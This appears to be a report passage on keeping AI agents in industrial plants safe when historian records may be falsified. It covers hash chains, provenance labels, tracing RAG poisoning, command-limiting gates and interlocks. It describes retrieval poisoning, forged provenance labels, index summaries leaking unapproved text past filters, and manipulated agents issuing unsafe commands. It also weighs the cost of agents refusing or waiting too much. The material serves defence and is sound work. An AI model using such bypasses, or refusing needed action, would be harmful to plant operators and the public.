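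### Limiting who can write

A data diode protects the plant's own historian from intruders on the business network. It has only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the business side, so data can leave the plant but nothing can return. An agent on the business network therefore queries a copy of the historian, which an intruder on that network can still edit. The diode also doesn't stop false values that originate inside the plant.

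The program that collects readings needs permission to add values to the historian but not to replace them. Engineers can make corrections through separate accounts, ideally with a second person's approval. These limits can fail if the software has a security flaw, as Claroty showed with Proficy Historian, so someone also needs to monitor writes.

MITRE's *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025) refines MITRE's advice to raise an alert when an unrecognised program overwrites a device's values. To limit false alarms, it advises against alerting when an authorised engineer made the change, or when the change fell within an approved maintenance window and has matching paperwork. An insider with a valid account could exploit those exceptions. The entry also recommends checking for readings that stay implausibly steady while the process is changing, which might catch a frozen value.

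### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Append-only storage keeps every old entry and adds corrections as new ones. A hash chain makes it possible to check that nobody has broken this rule. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint depends on the one before it. *QCIVET* (2026) gives the formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the fingerprint of record i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data.

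A toy function shows how this works with three level readings. The fingerprint starts at zero. For each record, the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the level in centimetres and keeps the last three digits. In this example, someone changes the 2 a.m. level from 510 cm to 310 cm.

| Time | Original level | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
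| 1 a.m. | 470 cm | 470 | 470 |
| 2 a.m. | 510 cm | 900 | 700 |
| 3 a.m. | 550 cm | 850 | 450 |

If the falsifier changes only the level, the stored fingerprint of 900 no longer matches the 2 a.m. record. Replacing that fingerprint with 700 moves the mismatch to 3 a.m., where the stored fingerprint is 850 but the calculation now gives 450. The falsifier has to recalculate every later fingerprint to make the chain consistent again.

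Anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain in moments. The only remaining evidence would be a copy of the original final fingerprint, 850, held somewhere the falsifier can't reach. If the falsifier controls that copy too, the new chain is as convincing as the old one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it infeasible, under standard assumptions, to find a different record with the same fingerprint. However, a stronger function does not prevent someone from rebuilding the chain.

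The outside copy should include the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that deleting the latest records leaves no mismatch, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A plant could send its latest fingerprint and entry count every hour to an insurer, a regulator or a public timestamping service. This would not protect records added since the last hourly copy.

Two refinements make the method more practical. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes schemes whose secret key changes as the log grows. If the device destroys each old key, an intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in. The paper's own design uses a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines fingerprints in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. An agent can check one reading from a log of a million against the root with about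 20 fingerprints instead of processing the entire log.

Blockchains spread the log among several parties so that no single custodian can rewrite it. According to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reviews have found that many such proposals for legal evidence never get beyond laboratory prototypes, because they are complex and add little when the custodian is also the party that must prove the records are intact. Sending a fingerprint of the log to an outside party is probably enough for most plants.

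### Edits that a plant needs to make

The audit trail has to record legitimate changes, such as late data and recalibrations, so that an agent can distinguish them from tampering.

A genuine reading that arrives late can look like a replay. *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka* (2026) describes a system that accepts a record only if its timestamp is later than that of the device's last accepted record. This stops replays but would also reject a genuine reading that arrived after a newer one. A historian could accept the late reading if its signature is valid and its sequence number fills a known gap. It could then store both the measurement and arrival times.

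After a recalibration, the historian should keep the raw reading and store the corrected value beside it, along with the formula, the engineer's name and the calibration certificate. Overwriting the raw reading would destroy the only value the device signed.

Many historians compress data by discarding readings that lie close to a straight line between their neighbours, so a fingerprint of the full series won't match the series that is stored. With a Merkle tree, the plant can still verify each reading it kept, provided it also kept the fingerprints needed to recompute the root. Values that the historian later interpolates between those readings have no signature, so it should label them as calculated.

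A complete trail would also have to include the first insertion of bulk laboratory results, for which the OPC Foundation's standard does not require a modification record.

### Comparing the historian with network traffic

The messages that carry readings between controllers and the historian are another record of what happened. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) presents PVParser, a program that recovers readings from copies of these messages without adding traffic to the plant's network.

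A message is often hard to decode because it is one long string of bytes with no labels. A 129-byte message can be divided into fields in about 10³⁸ ways. PVParser first finds the regular polling messages that carry readings, then searches for the division that makes the most sense for the message as a whole. Finally, it matches each decoded series to a historian tag by comparing their shapes, ranges and distributions of values.

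On recordings from the SWaT treatment plant, PVParser correctly decoded 35 of the 36 historian variables that changed over time. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, it decoded 26 of 28. A variable counted as correct if at least about 95 percent of its historian values matched the traffic. When Sheng and colleagues required every value to match, the SWaT figure fell to 24, mainly because the network carries readings more often than the historian samples them. A mismatch is therefore not always evidence of tampering.

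PVParser also recovered 12 of the 13 variables that two experts had identified by hand as being exchanged between SWaT's controllers. This mattered in the two "split-view" attacks, in which the historian received replayed, normal-looking values while the controllers exchanged manipulated ones. Sheng and colleagues gave the recovered values to two existing attack detectors, PASAD and GeCo. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

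| Attack and detector | Historian only | With recovered values | With recovered values and a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split view 1, PASAD | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Split view 1, GeCo | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Split view 2, PASAD | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Split view 2, GeCo | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the first attack, PASAD took an average of 187 seconds to raise a valid alarm using the historian alone, and 6 seconds using the recovered values and the comparison. The comparison only confirmed or dismissed alarms that the detector was unsure about, so an attack that triggered no alarm could still go undetected.

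Sheng and colleagues built these attacks by inserting attack values into normal recordings, because the available attack data did not include matching traffic and historian records. The scores may be better than they would be in a working plant. A disagreement also doesn't show which value is true, and in a split-view attack both may be false. If a compromised controller sends the same false value to every recipient, there is no disagreement to detect.

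PVParser needs unencrypted messages with a stable layout, so encrypting readings at the sensor would stop it from working. Signing the readings without encrypting them would leave the values readable, but PVParser would have to learn the new message format. The plant can check last month's history only if it also saved the traffic or the decoded values at the time, somewhere the historian's administrators can't edit them.

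### Tracing a bad answer to a document

A search over maintenance notes may return several passages, so investigators need to find out which one misled the agent. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics for this purpose. The program starts with a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong. It retrieves the five closest passages, and a language model judges whether each one encourages that answer. The program removes the flagged passages and repeats the search until it has found five harmless ones. In tests with three attacks and three sets of questions, it classified at least 97.4 percent of passages correctly.

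It did much worse against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that it missed 61 to 80 percent of the poisoned passages in four such attacks on Natural Questions. Their own method, RAGOrigin, missed almost none. It scores each passage on how closely it matches the question and how much it raises the likelihood of the wrong answer, then splits the passages into two groups by score.

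*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces an error to particular words by hiding parts of the retrieved text and running the model again. A plant could then remove one false sentence from an incident report and keep the rest. The words the method identified overlapped closely with the inserted ones, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.98 out of 1 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder set. The method requires a log of the exact text given to the model, which a plant would have to start keeping before anything went wrong.

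All of these methods depend on somebody noticing the bad answer. RAGForensics also instructs its model to ignore whether a passage is true, so if an engineer mistakenly reports a correct answer as wrong, the program may flag the accurate record behind it. For a historian query, the log gives the tag and the time, which makes the value easy to trace, but it is hard to establish whether that value was false.

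### Attaching provenance to documents

A plant can also check where a document came from before an agent reads it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective one excluded any document whose fingerprint was not on an approved list, regardless of its content.

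Some attacks still succeeded because the system had also written summaries of the people, things and relationships in each document when it built its index. The filter blocked an unapproved document's passages but not these summaries. In a test, an unregistered amendment's wording reached the model through the summaries in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Everything derived from a document therefore needs that document's provenance label. The filter also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine one, and a plant's newest incident report may be the one an engineer most needs.

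*RAGShield* (2026) blocks documents without a valid signature, then compares the numbers in the rest across sources. This comparison could expose a false figure in a properly signed report, but it fails if most of the sources are compromised.

Agents can lose these labels when they merge old memories into shorter ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48 of them, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust its source. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Labels can also be forged. In another study the paper cites, one planted line of text made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it should have flagged. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the program that runs the tools attach the label, so that neither the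 model nor the retrieved text can write it.

### What the agent should receive

An agent that receives only "3.1 m" can't detect that someone changed the value this morning. A fixed program should return each value with the information needed to judge it, as in this example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | 3.10 m |
| Source | Level gauge 1, through controller 1; the original reading has a valid signature, the current value has none |
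| Time | Measured at 02:00:00, stored at 02:00:04 |
| Edit history | Changed from 5.10 m at 09:14 by an engineer's account; reason given as "recalibration"; no certificate attached |
| Quality flag | Good; measured, not calculated |

The edit might be legitimate, but the agent can now report both values and the missing certificate. The program should also distinguish "no signature" from "invalid signature", since many older instruments can't sign anything.

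A quality flag of "good" usually means only that the instrument and its connection reported no fault, so a replayed reading could carry the same flag. Joo and Kim's agents made far fewer mistakes when they received names, units and quality flags, but that experiment added all three together and used true records. It does not show how well an agent would use an edit history to recognise a false record.

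## What should an agent be allowed to do on history it cannot verify?

When a check on the records fails, or the data for it are missing, an agent should be allowed to request a new reading, alert a person and make changes that are safe under every plausible explanation. It should not add risk until someone has confirmed the plant's condition from evidence outside the archive. A fixed program has to enforce these limits, because the agent's own judgement may be based on the suspect records. During some faults, however, waiting is the more dangerous choice.

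### Five choices for the tank

The tank's flow records imply that the level rose by 2.4 m, but the level record shows a rise of only 0.4 m. Suppose the latest recorded level is 3.1 m and the tank overflows at 6 m. If only one thing is wrong, and small measurement errors are ignored, these are the possibilities:

| Explanation | True level now | Change per hour at present | Change per hour with 20 m³/h less inflow |
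|---|---|---|---|
| The latest level reading is too low | 5.1 m | +40 cm | 0 |
| The level reading from six hours ago is too high | 3.1 m | +40 cm | 0 |
| A flow record is wrong, or the tank is leaking | 3.1 m | +7 cm | −33 cm |

In the worst case, the tank will overflow in two and a quarter hours even if nobody changes anything, so an agent that only refuses the operator's request for more inflow has not made the tank safe.

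The most useful response is a new measurement. If a technician reads a gauge on the tank itself and finds 5.1 m, the stored level is false. If the gauge shows 3.1 m, a second reading an hour later narrows down the cause. A rise of 40 cm would mean the flow records are right and the old level reading was wrong, while a rise of 7 cm would suggest a faulty flow meter or a leak.

While the technician is on the way, the agent could choose an action that is safe under every explanation in the table, such as cutting the inflow by 20 m³/h. The level would then hold steady or fall slowly, and a tank at 3.1 m would take more than six hours to drop to 1 m. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of checks on autonomous machines, applies similar reasoning to braking. A program subtracts the uncertainty from the measured gap and blocks or changes the movement if the result is shorter than the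 stopping distance. However, this approach covers only the explanations someone thought of, so the cut might be too small if two of the tank's records are false.

The agent could act partially by granting some of the request, such as raising the inflow to 140 m³/h for half an hour. This would bring the level to 5.5 m at worst, but use up almost half of the remaining room. Like a mass balance, it also wouldn't reveal a constant error in the level gauge. Partial action makes more sense when it takes load off doubtful equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of reducing a plant's throughput instead of demanding more cooling.

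Handing over to a person helps only if that person can check something besides the historian, which will show them the same 3.1 m reading. The agent should give that person the 100 m³ imbalance, the possible causes and the time left before the tank could overflow.

The last choice is to fall back to conventional control, letting the plant's ordinary level controller set the inflow. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes an established form of this, called Simplex, in which an advanced controller runs only while a trusted module can keep the plant safe or switch to a verified fallback. The level controller works well as a fallback if someone altered only the stored history, because it reads the live gauge. If the gauge is wrong, the controller will keep filling a tank that appears half empty.

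### What the agencies advise

In the nine-agency guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because models may be unreliable and can invent plausible facts. False history adds another reason, since it can mislead a model that invents nothing. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so deciding that a tank will not overflow could count as a safety decision if a spill would hurt someone or damage property.

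The guidance also asks operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions;
- provide a way to revert to traditional automation or manual operation;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant stops using the AI system;
- push data out of the control network, so that the AI system has no standing connection into it.

Pushing data outward helps protect the plant from intruders, as a data diode does, but it makes verification harder. An agent that only receives exported data cannot query a live sensor when a stored value looks wrong. A person has to fetch the new reading, or the plant has to routinely send readings from a second gauge.

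The NSA (2025), the US electronic intelligence agency, announced this guidance on 3 December 2025. On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026) announced a companion document about agents, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). *Careful adoption* refers readers to the 2025 guidance for industrial plants, so it supplements the earlier advice. Both documents are advisory.

The 2026 document is more specific about uncertainty. By default, an agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer when the situation is unclear. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters when history is false, because an agent that believes a false level has no reason to think its next action needs approval. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also recommend denying agents write access to logs, which would stop an agent from adding its own mistakes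 to those records.

They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. Read strictly, this advice would rule out most agents that change a plant's settings. On 11 August 2026, ASD (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

### A gate that predicts the consequences

TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy designed for power grids, shows how a program can enforce limits without trusting the agent. The agent has no credentials to operate equipment and can only submit four types of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command names real equipment and uses permitted values. It then applies the command to a model of the grid's present state and calculates the resulting power flows.

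The gate releases the command only if the grid stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected load stays within set budgets. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits the command would break, and passes the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy tested the gate on a 14-bus model grid. A random program simulated a manipulated agent and produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. The gate released none. It also blocked no safe commands in all 1,000 trials, 500 of which had no attack. But the same grid model determined which commands counted as unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the gate followed its own rules.

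The more informative test gave the gate wrong data about the grid. The table shows the share of unsafe commands it accepted.

| Size of the error | Load readings wrong by up to this much | Every line's true capacity lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The load errors were random in direction, so they partly cancelled out, while the capacity errors all made the grid look stronger than it was. Someone falsifying load records could push every error in the harmful direction, so the left-hand column probably understates the danger from deliberate falsification.

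Rafy suggests safety margins and checks that measurements are recent, and accepts that these would block more safe commands. But a recent timestamp wouldn't expose an old line rating that someone had altered. The gate also judges one command at a time and was not tested on sequences of commands that look acceptable individually but are harmful together.

### Limits on each command

A simpler kind of gate doesn't predict anything. In the live runs at the Korean test plant, Joo and Kim passed every command through a program that checked, in order:

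1. whether the agent was allowed to change that set point;
2. whether the new value was within a permitted range;
3. whether a person had recently changed something at the plant;
4. whether the change respected limits on step size, change per hour and total change, and a minimum wait between changes.

For example, the agent could set the humidity only between 3 and 7 percent. The program then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command. It refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a set point that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one changed a value by too much in a single step.

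*APEXA* (2026) applies similar limits to motors at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Its program checks each movement's range, speed and duration before sending the command, regardless of which language model proposed the movement.

Engineers set limits on the agent's actions in advance, so a false tank level cannot loosen them. The limits restrict how much a deceived agent can change the plant's operation and give people time to notice. But a change within the limits can still be unwise. A limit of 5 m³/h on each increase in inflow would not prevent an overflow if the tank is already within hours of one.

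Fixed limits also block sensible commands. Eleven of the blocked commands were for the chilled-water set point, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance.

### A safety system with its own sensors

A separate safety system can protect a plant even when the plant's history is false, because the system acts on readings from its own sensors. For the tank, this could be a float switch at 5.7 m that closes the inlet valve. The switch would work the same way whether the historian showed 3.1 m or 5.1 m.

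*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) builds this separation into a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Its eleven interlocks, or automatic protective actions, respond to the plant's true state, while the ordinary controllers receive readings that may be wrong. The agents cannot override the interlocks or change their thresholds.

One of the simulated faults makes the reactor's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. The controller normally holds the pressure at 3.0 bar, so it would let the true pressure climb towards 4.2 bar. At 4.0 bar, an interlock would stop the heating and signal the vents to open fully, even though the controller's reading was still below 3.0 bar.

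An interlock can signal a vent to open but cannot repair one that is stuck. Real safety sensors, unlike the simulated ones, also fail, and Triton showed that attackers can reach safety controllers over a network. Engineers also rely on stored records to know when each device was last tested, so a false note that the float switch passed its test could leave a broken switch in service.

### The case against caution

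Caution can overwhelm operators with alarms. At the false-alarm rate that Urbina and colleagues measured, a tank tampered with once a year would produce roughly 3,000 false alarms for each real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Refusals also reduce output, as they did on Xia's simulated feeder.

A plant can reduce this burden by having a program check every doubtful level against a second gauge and call a person only if the two disagree. As on the feeder, the plant could also reserve the strictest checks for actions near a limit.

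Requiring a person's approval can also fail. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook problems the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Someone who has approved a hundred sound recommendations may barely read the next one. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. Asking for approval less often, and only for actions that are hard to reverse, would probably help too.

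The most serious objection is that doing nothing can be dangerous. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With three of the four language models they tested, agents whose proposals had to pass validation cut the stops to between five and eight. A gate that refused every proposal would have lost that benefit.

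The quality of the check mattered most for the smallest model. Its agent had 13 stops with no validation, 7 with fixed checks on evidence, authority and procedure, and 15 when a second call to the same model judged each proposal. These results show that inaction can be harmful, but they are weaker evidence about false history because only one of the ten fault types was a false reading. The simulated plant also did not change while the agent decided.

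A gate can account for the harm waiting could do by assessing "do nothing" as one of its options. One validator in the study simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and, if none fully restored the plant, chose the best one that improved on doing nothing. The simulation started from the plant's true state, which a real gate with false records wouldn't know. Such a gate would have to repeat the comparison for each plausible state. In the tank example, cutting the inflow is better than waiting if the tank is nearly full and does little harm if it isn't.

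Engineers can also approve a few emergency actions in advance. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robot commands, blocks ordinary ones when a check fails but can still let the robot stop, return to a safe position or call for help. Choosing these actions for a chemical plant is harder because stopping everything is not always safe. When the pressure in the simulated reactor first gets too high, the interlock keeps the feed running because the incoming liquid helps absorb heat.

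Manual operation may not last long enough to be the only fallback. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Checking months of suspect history could easily take longer. Meanwhile, a plant could keep its conventional controllers running on live readings that staff have checked, and let the agent read data and advise but not change settings.
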